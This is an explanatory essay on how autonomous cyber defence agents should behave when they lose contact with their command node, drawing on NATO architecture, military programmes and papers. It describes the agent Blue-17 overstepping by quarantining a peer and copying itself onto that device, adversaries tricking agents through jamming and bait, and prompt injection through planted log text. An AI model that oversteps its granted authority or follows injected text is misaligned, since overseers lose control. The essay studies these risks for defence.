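# How Autonomous Cyber Defence Agents Should Act When Their Command Node Cannot Be Reached

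## Defensive agents, command nodes and how contact is lost

An autonomous cyber defence agent is software that monitors a device or network, detects hostile activity and can act against it without human instruction. In military designs, the agent answers to a command node (which military writers call the C2 node, for command and control), a central system, run by people or software, that directs and supports all the agents under it. When the agent finds what looks like malware, it can ask the command node what to do. On a contested network, one that an adversary is jamming or watching, or has partly taken over, it may get no reply. The agent must then wait, contain the threat or remove it on its own judgement, and the people who deploy it have to decide beforehand which of these it should do.

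Ordinary security products already do some of this work, such as antivirus programs that quarantine files and firewalls that drop suspicious traffic. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, acknowledges this but calls the newer kind of agent "a doer, not merely a watcher", because it would also plan a response of several steps, carry it out and repair the damage afterwards. Remediation is anything an agent does to stop or remove a threat. Containment is remediation that only limits the threat and can be reversed, such as redirecting the malware's traffic to a decoy. A destructive action, such as deleting software or data, cannot be fully reversed. This difference matters more when an agent is out of contact, because nobody is there to catch its mistakes.

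### The NATO reference architecture

In 2016 NATO set up a research group, IST-152, to work out what such an agent would need. Its members came from the US Army's research laboratory, the French company Thales, universities in Rome, Brno and Warsaw, and several other institutions. They published a first design in March 2018 and a heavily revised version, Kott, Théron and colleagues' *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, in September 2019. A reference architecture is a shared blueprint that names the parts an agent must have and the information that passes between them, so that agents from different countries have a chance of working together. As far as the group's members knew, no agent with these capabilities was available.

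The blueprint has five main functions. The agent senses the state of its host and compares it with patterns it already holds. If something looks wrong, a planning function proposes responses, and a selection step removes any that do not fit the agent's goals or the machine's configuration. An execution function carries out the plan and checks whether it worked, and a learning function should improve the agent's performance with experience. The agent uses the fifth function, collaboration and negotiation, to contact the command node or a peer agent (another defensive agent under the same command node) when one of the other functions needs help, for instance because it cannot reach a usable result alone. Under the blueprint, each agent should be able to solve its problem by itself, so contact is an aid rather than a precondition.

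An agent loses a good deal when it operates without contact with its command node. People or software at the node should be able to watch the agent, direct it, change its actions and update its code. The node can also see patterns that no single agent sees. Kott and colleagues give the example of a military vehicle in for maintenance. Malware crosses from the maintenance equipment into the system that controls the vehicle and starts probing for the battle management system, which handles tasking and status reports. The agents on board each notice something fairly small, first an unexpected scan and then a change to a configuration file outside the maintenance period. An agent at the command node notices that diagnostic alerts from this vehicle are becoming more frequent and queries the agents on board. The malware then tries to hijack the radio channel, and fails only because the agent guarding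 the radio has already had warning from the other two systems.

### Why the command node falls silent

Loss of contact means that the agent is receiving no authenticated messages from the command node. This definition covers every cause, even though the causes are not interchangeable. Kott and colleagues expect battlefield communication to be "limited and intermittent", and at times impossible.

The most obvious cause of lost contact is jamming, in which the adversary drowns out the radio link with noise. Friendly forces also switch off their own transmitters, because a transmission can give away a position. During radio silence the command node may be working normally, but an agent that tries to contact it can expose friendly forces. Asking for help over the network can also be risky, because malware watching the traffic may detect that a defender is present. Kott and colleagues accept that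 an agent will often have to work alone.

Links can break unintentionally when devices move. De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott (2019), in *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, describe battlefield networks as mobile collections of dissimilar devices, with little bandwidth or fixed infrastructure, that must re-form their connections whenever the layout changes. Contact lost through movement may well return without intervention, whereas jamming blocks it for as long as the adversary can keep jamming.

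De Lucia and colleagues expect the adversary to try to compromise, capture or destroy battlefield devices, and a command node is an especially valuable one. A captured node, unlike a destroyed one, may keep sending orders, and these will pass authentication if the captor holds its keys. By the definition above, the agent has not lost contact in this case, even though the enemy controls the node. The NATO group also sketches a distributed arrangement, in which agents make decisions among themselves with no master agent. This removes the single point of failure but makes coordination more complicated.

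Finally, the cause may be on the agent's own device. Kott warns that one of the first things sophisticated malware may do is degrade or spoof the link to a remote monitoring centre. In that case, the malware the agent is asking about also prevents it from getting an answer, so there is little point in waiting for the link to recover.

### The rule for an unanswered question

The 2019 architecture does have a rule for when the command node doesn't answer an agent's question. In a use case about coordination with the node, the agent sees an application behaving suspiciously in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running doubtful software, and asks whether to delete it. The node "may reply or not". If an authenticated reply arrives, the agent checks that it can carry out the order and answers "will do", or "cannot do" with a reason. It then makes a plan, checking whether critical services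 depend on the application, executes the plan and reports the result. If no reply arrives, the agent "performs a local decision".

Kott and colleagues spell out five steps for an agent that gets an answer from its command node, but only one for an agent that does not, which is to decide locally. They don't specify how long the agent should wait before it concludes that no reply is coming, or whether being alone should narrow what it may do. With or without contact, rules of engagement govern destructive actions, and the agent may take them only on the computer where it resides and only after assessing the risks and benefits. (The group counts quarantining software as destructive, though it is usually containment if the test is whether anyone can reverse it.) The group lists both an agent's fail-safe process and the effect that isolation should have on its goals as open research questions,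 so a designer who adopts the architecture gets very little guidance on how the agent should decide locally.

### The Blue-17 scenario

De Lucia and colleagues describe most clearly what a local decision might look like, in a scenario that the NATO group reprinted as an appendix titled "Twenty-Eight Seconds in the Life of an AICA". In it, friendly forces are Blue and the adversary is Red. Blue-17 is a defensive agent on a device such as an Android phone. Blue-19 and Blue-23 are its peers on neighbouring devices, Blue-C2 is the command node, and Red-35 is malware that the adversary has placed on Blue-17's device.

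| Seconds from start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Blue-17 monitors network traffic and scans logs |
| 0.10 | Red-35 infiltrates the device; Blue-17 does not notice |
| 0.20 | Red-35 begins to operate; Blue-17 detects the activity and judges a compromise probable |
| 0.22 | Blue-17 asks Blue-C2 for instructions |
| 3 | No reply; Blue-17 asks Blue-19 and Blue-23 |
| 5 | Both peers receive the request |
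| 10 | The wait for the peers times out; Blue-17 chooses another course of action |
| 12 | Blue-17 blocks or redirects Red-35's communication |
| 23 | A reply arrives from Blue-23; Blue-17 finds it invalid |
| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's code |
| 28.3 | Blue-17 copies itself onto Blue-23's device |

De Lucia and colleagues call the durations "in no way representative" of the speed of real hardware or software, so the table shouldn't be used to set timeouts. What matters is the order of events and the rough shape of the timeline. Blue-17 takes 11.8 seconds to act against Red-35 after noticing it, and Red-35 is free to operate throughout. Blue-17 spends 9.78 of those seconds waiting for answers, 2.78 for the command node and 7 for its peers.

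Blue-17 sits outside the operating system it protects, so malware inside that system can neither detect it nor feed it false information. It examines traffic with a lightweight intrusion detector and checks the logs for events such as failed logins, abnormal crashes and programs gaining privileges they should not have. To contact the command node, Blue-17 encrypts its request, splits it into small segments, disguises them as ordinary traffic and sends them by different routes to an address that changes over time according to an algorithm all the agents know. These precautions make the request hard to intercept, but splitting it presumably also makes it easier to lose, since one missing segment could spoil the whole request.

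Blue-17 had requested verification of its detection before doing anything destructive. When it gets no reply, it takes the milder step of isolating Red-35 and its communications in a honeypot, a decoy system where a defender can watch an attacker at work. De Lucia and colleagues explain that the agent is not confident in its detection. This is slightly at odds with their later remark that a fully autonomous agent, which they take Blue-17 to be, must be highly confident in both the detection and its chosen response. They also describe a semi-autonomous version that would defer to a human analyst whenever its confidence was low or moderate. On a jammed network, that version's request would also go unanswered.

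Blue-23's reply comes with a timestamp and a cryptographic signature, a code that only the genuine sender should be able to produce. The signature is invalid, so Blue-17 rejects the message, concludes that Blue-23 may be compromised, and quarantines it. Blue-17 then sends a fresh copy of itself, in an encrypted message, to the software that manages Blue-23's container. That software authenticates the request and lets the copy overwrite Blue-23. It is very doubtful that one invalid signature justifies such a drastic step against another device. Blue-17 also treats a friendly peer more harshly than it treated the suspected malware, which is odd.

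Taken apart, the scenario contains four decisions:

1. How long to wait. De Lucia and colleagues speak only of a "reasonable waiting time" and give no method for finding one.
2. Whom else to ask. Blue-17 turns to two neighbours, though each further message is another chance for the adversary to notice it.
3. What to do when nobody answers. Blue-17 picks containment, but only after both waits have run out. It could have redirected the traffic at once and gone on asking.
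4. How to treat a late reply. Blue-23's message arrives 13 seconds after the timeout and 11 seconds after Blue-17 has acted. Because the message is invalid, the scenario never reaches the harder case, a genuine late reply that contradicts what the agent has already done.

### How near such agents are to use

IST-152 outlined a development programme in three phases, lasting about two years, three years, and three to four years. The last phase would cover cooperation between agents, interaction with people, and trustworthiness. If work had started at once, the programme would have ended in 2027 or 2028. By late 2026 governments were buying or planning defensive agents, but these were not yet much like Blue-17.

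The US Army's Project Griffin grew out of a tabletop exercise on 27 April 2026, which brought 14 senior executives from technology companies to the Pentagon, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. In the scenario, an adversary launched thousands of autonomous cyber attacks at once, the Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, recalled in AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. In August the Army asked industry to build the project's central component, the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON). The call for solutions, reproduced in IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, describes a system that takes in security alerts and separates real threats from false positives (harmless activity that a detector judges hostile). When activity meets specified thresholds, IRON would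 isolate hosts or block traffic through the Army's existing security tools, and log every action. The Army received over 100 submissions and chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total, Harper (2026) reports in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*.

The pilot is small, and people remain in charge of it. Pugh spoke of agents that respond together with a human operator "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously", and acknowledged open policy and legal questions. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, told DefenseScoop's audience at about the same time that humans were still responsible for all risk. But one of his command's task forces has "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, a DefenseScoop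 report of October 2026.

Unlike Blue-17, IRON would work where data from the Army's many sensors come together, which makes it more like a command node than an agent on a phone in the field. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* lists the safeguards in the solicitation: confidence thresholds that administrators can adjust, a "master kill switch" that stops pending higher-tier actions within seconds, and an "undo" function. The kill switch works only while administrators can reach the system, and the other two safeguards work best then. An agent in a jammed vehicle would keep the thresholds it had when it lost contact.

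Britain's programme is at an earlier stage. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, describes Cyber Shield in its Annual Review 2026 as the UK's programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response", in which AI systems take actions as well as give advice. GCHQ's director wants the capability operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against threats in real time. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the NCSC admits to "significant delivery challenges" and will begin with network defenders in government and critical infrastructure. Under the plan, each organisation controls the agents it runs.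 A water company's agent that lost contact with the national network might therefore still be able to reach the company's own staff, a fallback that Blue-17 lacks.

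## The case for and against letting the agent act alone

An agent that can reach neither its command node nor local staff needs a default response to suspected malware. Most of the debate concerns three defaults. Under *hold and record*, the agent keeps monitoring and saves evidence but leaves the suspected malware alone. Under *contain only*, it may also contain the suspected malware, for instance by suspending its process. Under *remediate fully*, it may also take destructive action within its rules of engagement.

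*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) sets out a similar ladder of states for defensive agents in a security operations centre, the team of analysts who watch an organisation's network. In the advisory state, the agent proposes actions and a person approves them. In the reversible state, the agent acts alone but must be able to undo the action within a set time. A high-impact state covers actions such as freezing an account that a critical service depends on, and a halt state suspends the agent. The framework doesn't fit an isolated agent exactly, because an advisory agent with nobody to approve its proposals can only hold and record.

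A contain-only policy is not automatically a safe middle option, because an action that is reversible in software can have irreversible consequences. An agent can restart a suspended braking controller in well under a second, but the vehicle may already have crashed.

### The argument from necessity

Alexander Kott, who chaired the NATO group, makes the main case for independence in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (2018). He argues that future armies will have too many devices, in networks too complex and fast-moving, for people to defend. He expects soldiers to be few, dispersed and busy with other things, and central defence to struggle when the enemy interferes with communications. He concludes that autonomous agents are necessary. His argument relies on the speed of events, the shortage of people and the loss of communications, which don't all support the same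 default behaviour.

Speed is the most familiar of these. Booker and Musman (2020), in *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, argue that attacks can move far too fast for a person to approve each response. They propose that people state their preferences about costs and benefits beforehand and let the agent plan accordingly. Kott gives the example of criminals taking control of a car at high speed, which requires a response within seconds or less. Evidence for this premise has grown since. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point cite an attack in September 2025 in which Anthropic's model Claude directed penetration-testing tools against several networks with little human help. In December 2026 the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive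 cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

The speed of malware is a strong argument against hold and record, because fast malware will have finished before anyone reads the record. It is a much weaker argument for deletion, because suspending a process takes about as long as killing it. Against fast malware the agent has to act early, when it has had the least time to be sure, which is a reason to prefer an action it can undo. One exception is malware that has already altered a device's firmware, since suspending the process leaves that damage in place.

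The scarcity of human experts is a more ambiguous argument. Kott and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect a vehicle's crew to have the skill or time for cyber defence. Théron and Kott (2019), in *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, expect the complexity, speed and scale of events to overwhelm even cybersecurity operators. This partly supports full remediation, because containment leaves work for someone else to finish. If no expert comes for a week, the vehicle goes a week without the quarantined program, whether it was malicious or not. But scarcity also means that nobody is around to reinstall what the agent wrongly deletes. An agent that carries clean copies of important software can repair many of its own mistakes, and providing those copies seems better than giving the agent more freedom to delete.

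When the link is broken, something on the device must be able to act, but this does not establish how forcefully it should act. Kott considers the agent necessary even if it is less capable than a competent remote centre, and accepts that outside intervention becomes essential if malware defeats it. On this view, the agent's job is to keep the platform working until help is available again. Containment is enough for that if it lasts as long as the isolation does.

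### Weighing action against inaction

These premises leave open whether the agent's mistakes would be worse than the attack. Kott and colleagues admit that an agent might "break" the friendly computer, disable important software or corrupt data, and that developers can reduce this risk but not remove it. They argue that in a military setting, one has to balance the risk against the death or destruction the enemy causes if the agent does not act. Kott later extends the argument to any user of such agents and concedes that it is "a not fully comforting answer".

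The argument is sound as a comparison between acting and doing nothing, but full remediation also has to do better than containment. Suppose that malware left alone would do 100 units of harm, and that the agent puts the probability of a real compromise at 0.6. Containment reduces the malware's harm to 20 units but causes an average of 5 units of disruption to the agent's own side. Full remediation reduces the harm to 5 units but causes an average of 40 units of disruption, because it sometimes breaks something important.

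| Default | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Hold and record | 0.6 × 100 = 60 |
| Contain only | 0.6 × 20 + 5 = 17 |
| Remediate fully | 0.6 × 5 + 40 = 43 |

With these invented numbers, removal has an expected loss of 43 and doing nothing has one of 60, so Kott's comparison favours removal. Containment has a lower expected loss than either. But if containment allows 80 units of loss, its expected loss rises to 53 and removal becomes the best choice. The case for full remediation therefore depends on containment failing, and neither speed, scarcity nor a broken link establishes that it will.

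Théron and Kott also warn that a cyber adversary plans many moves ahead, so the agent should choose actions that help win the battle, as countering a single move may only trigger retaliation. Deleting malware can reveal to its operator that a defender is present, and the NATO group expects malware to hunt for the agent once it detects one. Blocking traffic can also expose the agent, though a good decoy may not. The risk of exposure is probably the best argument for hold and record, which keeps the agent hidden. However, an isolated agent cannot pass the record to anyone, so the malware operates freely while the agent gathers evidence.

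The agent may also not be good enough to act alone. In 2018 Kott wrote that operating intelligently on such a battlefield was beyond the AI of the time. AI has improved greatly since then, but Kott also noted that the agent must run on small, frugal processors because enemy interference will limit access to larger computers elsewhere. That constraint still applies. The strongest models run in data centres, so an isolated agent has to rely on whatever fits on its device.

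### What can go wrong without supervision

The most obvious danger is that a false positive leads the agent to deny service to its own side. Kang and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that sees files being renamed in bulk on a critical application server, a typical sign of ransomware. It isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes the account the service runs under. The renaming turns out to be an approved data migration, and customers lose the service. Kang and colleagues treat the agent as working in the reversible state throughout, although elsewhere they give freezing such an account as an example of high-impact action.

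False positives therefore count against both "contain only" and "remediate fully". The best defence of containment is that it can end as soon as somebody notices the error, and in this case the agent has a rehearsed way to restore the server. An isolated agent can still undo the containment but may not learn that it needs to. People on site may also reverse a containment that was correct. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), simulated users turned machines back on after the defender had turned them off.

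In the migration case, the agent lacked information more than skill. Dotterrer and colleagues note that defenders of real networks work with partial, noisy and often delayed information, while popular training simulators assume a complete view. Isolation removes more information, including what the command node knows about planned maintenance and attacks elsewhere. An agent arguably needs less of this information if it acts only on its own host, which is the only place the NATO design permits destructive actions. That argument holds fairly well for containment but less well for deletion, since other machines may depend on the deleted software in ways the agent cannot see.

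In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, an engineering director at the security company Illumio warns that the agents in Britain's Cyber Shield will be only as effective as their foundations, such as data quality and identity management, and could amplify existing weaknesses. A penetration tester at CybaVerse adds that many breaches come from process or configuration failures that an AI agent would not flag. These critics have a connected national system in mind. An isolated agent with a wrong inventory of its network is worse off, because it can't ask for a correction. Pete Luban of AttackIQ replies that defenders cannot wait for AI-driven attacks to mature before they adapt. That is a fair reason to deploy agents soon, but it doesn't settle how much authority to give them.

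### One mistake, many copies

A mistake becomes more serious when every vehicle in a fleet runs the same agent. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why systems built from the same model tend to fail together, using a result from the study of software reliability. The original formula concerns one system that creates a flaw and another that fails to catch it, but it adapts easily to two copies of one agent. Let w(x) be the probability that an agent wrongly attacks harmless software in situation x, and suppose that two copies face the same situation and err independently of each other once x is fixed. Averaged over all situations, the probability that both are wrong is

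P(both wrong) = (average of w)² + variance of w.

If two copies of an agent each err 2% of the time and every situation is equally difficult, the variance is zero and both err in 0.04% of cases, or one in 2,500. If instead all the errors come from one legitimate software update, which accounts for 2% of situations and which the agent misjudges every time, both copies err in 2% of cases, 50 times as often. If a fleet of 200 copies receives the update, all of them err.

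A command node in contact with the fleet would see 200 agents quarantining the same update file and could call them off, but an isolated agent sees only its own suspicious file. Agents allowed only to contain the file would leave the fleet without the program until contact returns, while agents allowed to delete it would leave 200 vehicles in need of repair. Hold and record avoids both outcomes, but it leaves the whole fleet exposed if the update is malicious. An adversary can also exploit the agents' shared weakness, because an input crafted to fool one model often fools others derived from it.

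Ghanem's central claim is that AI systems which build, defend and test software will fail together if they share a model. This remains a hypothesis, though measurements on pairs of systems lend it some support. Ghanem argues that using different models, conventional analysis tools and formal proofs can make the systems' failures independent again for the kinds of fault these methods cover. A small device may have no room for a second model, but it can probably check whether an update carries the supplier's valid signature.

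### When nobody can intervene

These errors last longer when no one can stop the agent. The NCSC urges organisations that deploy autonomous agents to provide an emergency shutdown and human oversight, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. Neither works remotely when the agent is isolated.

Kang and colleagues make this loss measurable. They define P_int as the probability that a qualified person can override the agent within a set time, and include it in a score for how far the organisation that deployed the agent must account for an action:

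L = α·(1 if the action was outside the agent's authority, otherwise 0) + β·(1 − P_int) + γ·(1 if required safeguards failed, otherwise 0).

The deploying organisation sets the weights α, β and γ. For an isolated agent, P_int is zero, so L is at least β even when the agent stays within its authority and every other safeguard works. The score doesn't forbid the action, but the organisation cannot claim that a supervisor might have stepped in.

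Kott replies that a person who intervened would usually make things worse. If a pedestrian steps in front of a self-driving car, the passenger is probably less alert than the car and should leave the controls alone. People are even less suited to cyber defence, which involves far more information and much shorter events. They should instead shape the agent beforehand, through its goals, training data and tests, and adjust its goals later.

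This argument is convincing for the first few seconds but much less so for the tenth hour. A supervisor too slow to prevent one wrong deletion could still prevent the next hundred, and the later adjustments that Kott relies on require contact. Crewed vehicles have a partial remedy, because the NATO requirements allow for a local controller as well as a remote one. Pressing a switch to suspend the agent takes far less skill than fighting malware, but the crew would need to know when to press it, and malware could try to persuade them to press it.

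### The control deficit and the NCSC's objection

Dotterrer and colleagues group many of these worries under the name "control deficit", the widening gap between what AI agents can do in cyber operations and people's ability to use them responsibly. They describe a loop in which technical weaknesses make operators distrust the agents, so organisations delay deployment and policymakers don't get the experience they need to write good rules. Meanwhile adversaries adopt the same technology, which pushes defenders to deploy agents before anyone has fixed the weaknesses.

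They think defence faces the harder technical problem. An attacking agent can be useful if it does one narrow task well, but a defensive agent has to work continuously on a changing network. Many defensive agents learn by trial and error in simulators and accept only inputs of a fixed size, so they need retraining for a network of a different size, which is awkward on a battlefield where devices keep dropping out. Agents built on language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions contained in text it should treat only as data. Malware could plant such text in a log file, and an isolated agent would have no supervisor to notice the change in its behaviour.

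The claim of a control deficit rests on the expert judgement of a four-person team that met weekly for three months. Nobody has measured the deficit, and the claim concerns AI agents in general. Isolation makes the deficit worse by removing the human review that might compensate for the other gaps. But the West Point paper also gives the best reply. If people must verify every action, the benefit of autonomy disappears, and waiting until every gap has closed gives the adversary the initiative. A contain-only policy is a reasonable response to both sides of this argument, since the agent can act at once and most of its errors can be corrected later.

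Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, goes further in *One does not simply defend agentically*, arguing that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. Martin (2026) reports the reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker gets a clear signal of success when an exploit works or malware "calls home", and automated tools handle such signals well. Defenders often have no equivalent signal, and they act on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the disruption they are trying to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, and that agentic defence is not yet ready to be relied on.

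Taken literally, Chismon's advice rules out everything except hold and record. But Chismon is writing for organisations that have someone to consult. On a jammed vehicle, if the agent doesn't decide, there may be no one else who can. A person can still be accountable for the agent's policy, as a commander is for standing orders. The point about success signals also holds only in part, because an agent can check whether a suspect program's traffic has stopped, but not whether it blocked the right program.

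Chismon's post also offers five criteria for judging the risk of automation: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Suspending one unfamiliar process on one host is low-risk in terms of reach and reversibility, while wiping the vehicle's main computer is risky by almost all five criteria. The case against full remediation is therefore stronger than the case against containment. On the broader claim that AI favours attackers, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine proposed arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one.

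### The adversary's dilemma

The agent errors discussed so far have been accidental, but an adversary can also provoke them. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports cyber-range trials in which AI attackers turned the defender's device-management tool into a control channel in 8 of 10 runs on an enterprise network. An attacker could similarly exploit an agent's authority to delete software, and may not need to capture the agent to do so.

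If the agent normally needs the command node's approval to delete software but may decide alone when out of contact, an adversary can trick it into destroying software it is meant to protect. The adversary makes a genuine program look infected, perhaps by planting a fragment of known malware among its files, and then jams the link. The agent deletes the program, although the command node would have refused the deletion.

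If the agent stops acting whenever it loses contact, an adversary can release real malware and jam the link, and the agent does nothing to stop it. Kang and colleagues include a rule of this kind in their worked example, where automatic containment drops back to the advisory state if information about planned changes is missing or stale. That is sensible in an office, where an analyst is close by and stale information usually means that someone forgot to update a calendar. On a contested network, the information goes stale because the enemy has cut the link, so the rule lets the enemy turn off automatic containment.

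Both designs are flawed because they make the agent's authority depend on the command link, which an adversary can jam. Jamming could then free the agent to take stronger action on its own judgement, or restrict it to weaker action, depending on the design. The agent should therefore have the same standing authority, given the same evidence, whether the link is up or down.

An adversary will choose its bait carefully, so suppose that wrongly deleting the chosen program does 70 units of harm, compared with the average of 40 in the earlier example, and wrongly containing it does 15. The agent has standing authority only to contain programs, so falling for the bait would do 15 units of harm rather than 70.

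| Rule when contact is lost | Loss from jamming plus bait | Loss from jamming plus real malware | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence loosens limits; agent deletes | 70 | 5 + 40 = 45 | 70 |
| Silence freezes agent; agent holds | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Silence changes nothing; agent contains | 15 | 20 + 5 = 25 | 25 |

An adversary that knows the rule will choose the more damaging attack, so the comparison should use the last column. Keeping authority constant reduces the worst loss to 25. Bait still works, but the agent now quarantines the program instead of deleting it, and jamming no longer provokes a stronger reaction. Because the agent never needed permission to contain a threat, it also doesn't have to wait for a timeout before doing so.

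One drawback is that the agent still cannot get the approval it needs for deletion, so jamming protects any malware that containment fails to stop. If containment lets through 80 units instead of 20, the loss from real malware rises to 85, and the rule that loosens limits has the smaller worst case, at 70. Jamming can also prolong a mistaken containment, so the figure of 15 might be right for an hour without the program but far too low for a week.

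The rule also limits commanders in ordinary operation, because anything they let the agent do alone they must also let it do when they are present and might have preferred to veto it. They can reduce the loss from persistent malware by adding a few destructive actions to the standing authority, such as deleting a file that exactly matches known malware when a clean replacement is on board. But each addition gives the adversary another action to try to trick the agent into taking.

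Jamming the link can loosen an agent's limits even if the written rule never mentions loss of contact. The agent might reasonably treat a dead link as a sign of attack and raise its estimate that a suspect program is malicious, and that higher estimate may be enough to permit stronger action.

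## Granting authority before contact is lost

If an agent is to have the same authority whether or not it can reach its command node, people have to write that authority down before the agent is deployed. This delegated authority is permission to take named actions under named conditions. The agent should not choose those actions or conditions itself. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber agencies of the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends that designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval, and that agents be unable to change their own privileges.

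### An authority table for a vehicle

Whether an action belongs on the list of those authorised in advance depends mostly on four properties. Reversibility is whether anyone can restore the earlier state. Reach is whether the effects stay on the agent's own host or extend to other friendly hosts or outside networks. The effect on the mission is what the force loses if the action turns out to be a mistake. These three determine how much harm a mistaken action would do. The fourth property is how quickly the action is needed, which determines how much harm waiting would do. An action that would do little harm if mistaken can go on the list without much argument. One that would do serious harm if mistaken belongs there only if waiting would also do serious harm, or if conditions on its use can make a mistake unlikely.

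Kott and colleagues divide the vehicle in the NATO design into communications, navigation, sensors, a payload such as a weapon or cargo system, a vehicle management system that controls the driving, and a battle management system, all joined by an internal network called a bus. The table below is an illustration for a crewed vehicle of this kind, with one agent on each host.

| Action | Reversible? | Reach | Cost of a mistake | Speed needed | When isolated |
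|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log activity, copy suspicious files | Nothing to reverse | Own host | None | Seconds | Allowed |
| Warn the crew and the vehicle's other agents | Nothing to reverse | Other hosts | Distraction | Seconds | Allowed |
| Refuse unscheduled configuration changes | Yes | Own host | Small | Seconds | Allowed |
| Redirect suspicious traffic to a decoy | Yes | Own host | Usually small | Seconds | Allowed |
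| Suspend a process that no critical service needs | Yes | Own host | Small | Seconds | Allowed |
| Suspend a steering or braking process | Only in software | Own host | Possible crash | Under a second | Conditions: vehicle stationary, or backup controller running |
| Disconnect its host from the bus | Yes | Other hosts | Other systems lose data | Seconds | Conditions: vehicle can drive safely without that host |
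| Quarantine a program | Usually | Own host | One function lost | Minutes | Conditions: original kept, no critical service depends on it |
| Delete a file | Only with a clean copy | Own host | One function lost | Hours | Conditions: exact match with known malware, clean replacement on board |
| Reinstall firmware | Not if it fails | Own host | Host lost | Hours | Conditions: vehicle stationary, signed copy, crew agrees |
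| Copy itself to another friendly device | Doubtful | Other hosts | Unknown | Hours | Conditions: orders name the destination and the circumstances |
| Quarantine or delete software on another host | Doubtful | Other hosts | Unknown | Minutes | Forbidden |
| Probe or attack an outside network | No | Outside networks | Harm to third parties | Rarely urgent | Forbidden |
| Delete logs or change its own authority | No | Own host | Mistakes hidden | Never urgent | Forbidden |
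| Wipe a host | No | Own host | Host and data lost | Hours | Forbidden |

The agent can use the same table when the link is up, but it can then also ask for approval to take an action the table rules out.

Deletion has strict conditions mainly because it can wait. Once the agent has suspended a malicious process, waiting an hour to delete the file does little extra harm. Firmware is a harder case, because containment cannot repair it and a failed reinstallation can leave the host useless. Requiring the crew's agreement is a reasonable check, but an uncrewed vehicle has no crew to ask, so its entry for reinstalling firmware should be "forbidden".

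The entries also depend on the host. If an agent wrongly suspends the navigation software, a human driver can keep driving by sight, while an uncrewed vehicle may have to stop. A designer therefore needs a version of the table for each host, and probably for each state of the vehicle. The agent must check that state without relying on a sensor whose readings malware could falsify, since a false report that the vehicle is stationary would give the agent the authority in the braking entry while the vehicle is moving.

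The prohibition on wiping is the most debatable. A vehicle about to be captured may hold cryptographic keys that its commander may want erased. A crew can erase them by hand. There is a case for letting an uncrewed vehicle's agent erase the keys alone, but the enemy could then try to fake the signs of capture so that the agent erases them and permanently cuts the vehicle off from its own side.

### Limits in the NATO architecture

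The table follows the NATO group's rule that an agent may take destructive actions only under rules of engagement and only on the computer where it resides. That limit is unclear when one agent is spread over several devices, which Kott and colleagues allow, because "the computer where the agent resides" could then mean most of the vehicle. They also require the agent to be able to influence every computing element it protects, including those in sensors and the devices that move physical parts. An agent can meet both requirements if it may take reversible actions on everything it protects but destructive ones only on a single host, which the grant of authority should name.

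A separate rule allows the agent to copy itself to a remote friendly device only under "exceptional and well-specified conditions of military necessity". Kott and colleagues acknowledge the old controversy over "good viruses", self-spreading programs meant to do something useful, which security experts had criticised and rejected. They reply that their agent is not a virus, because it spreads only under explicit conditions and only among authorised, cooperating devices.

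The reply depends on conditions that the group does not specify. Blue-17 copied itself onto its neighbour's device after a single invalid signature, which hardly seems exceptional on a network where an adversary forges messages. Isolation makes copying riskier, because the command node cannot count the copies or recall them. A usable rule might allow one copy, to a destination named in orders, only when the agent there has stopped working and the destination's own software has authenticated the request. It should also forbid the copy from copying itself again.

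### Authority that expires

A commander who grants authority may later want to withdraw it, but the order to do so will not arrive on a jammed network. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) addresses a similar problem in file storage. It proposes the lease, a contract under which the holder's rights end automatically after a fixed term. A workstation keeps a local copy of a central server's file. During the lease, the workstation can use the copy without checking with the server, and the server will not let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation becomes unreachable, the server waits until the lease runs out and then allows the change. This requires no further message because both machines already have the expiry time.

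A command node could lease authority to an agent in the same way, renewing it for as long as the commander is content and withdrawing it by letting it lapse. The holder gets slightly less than the full term, because the grant takes time to arrive and clocks disagree. In simplified form, Gray and Cheriton's formula is

usable term = max(0, T − d − ε),

where T is the term the server grants, d is the time the grant takes to reach the holder and be processed, and ε is an allowance for clock error.

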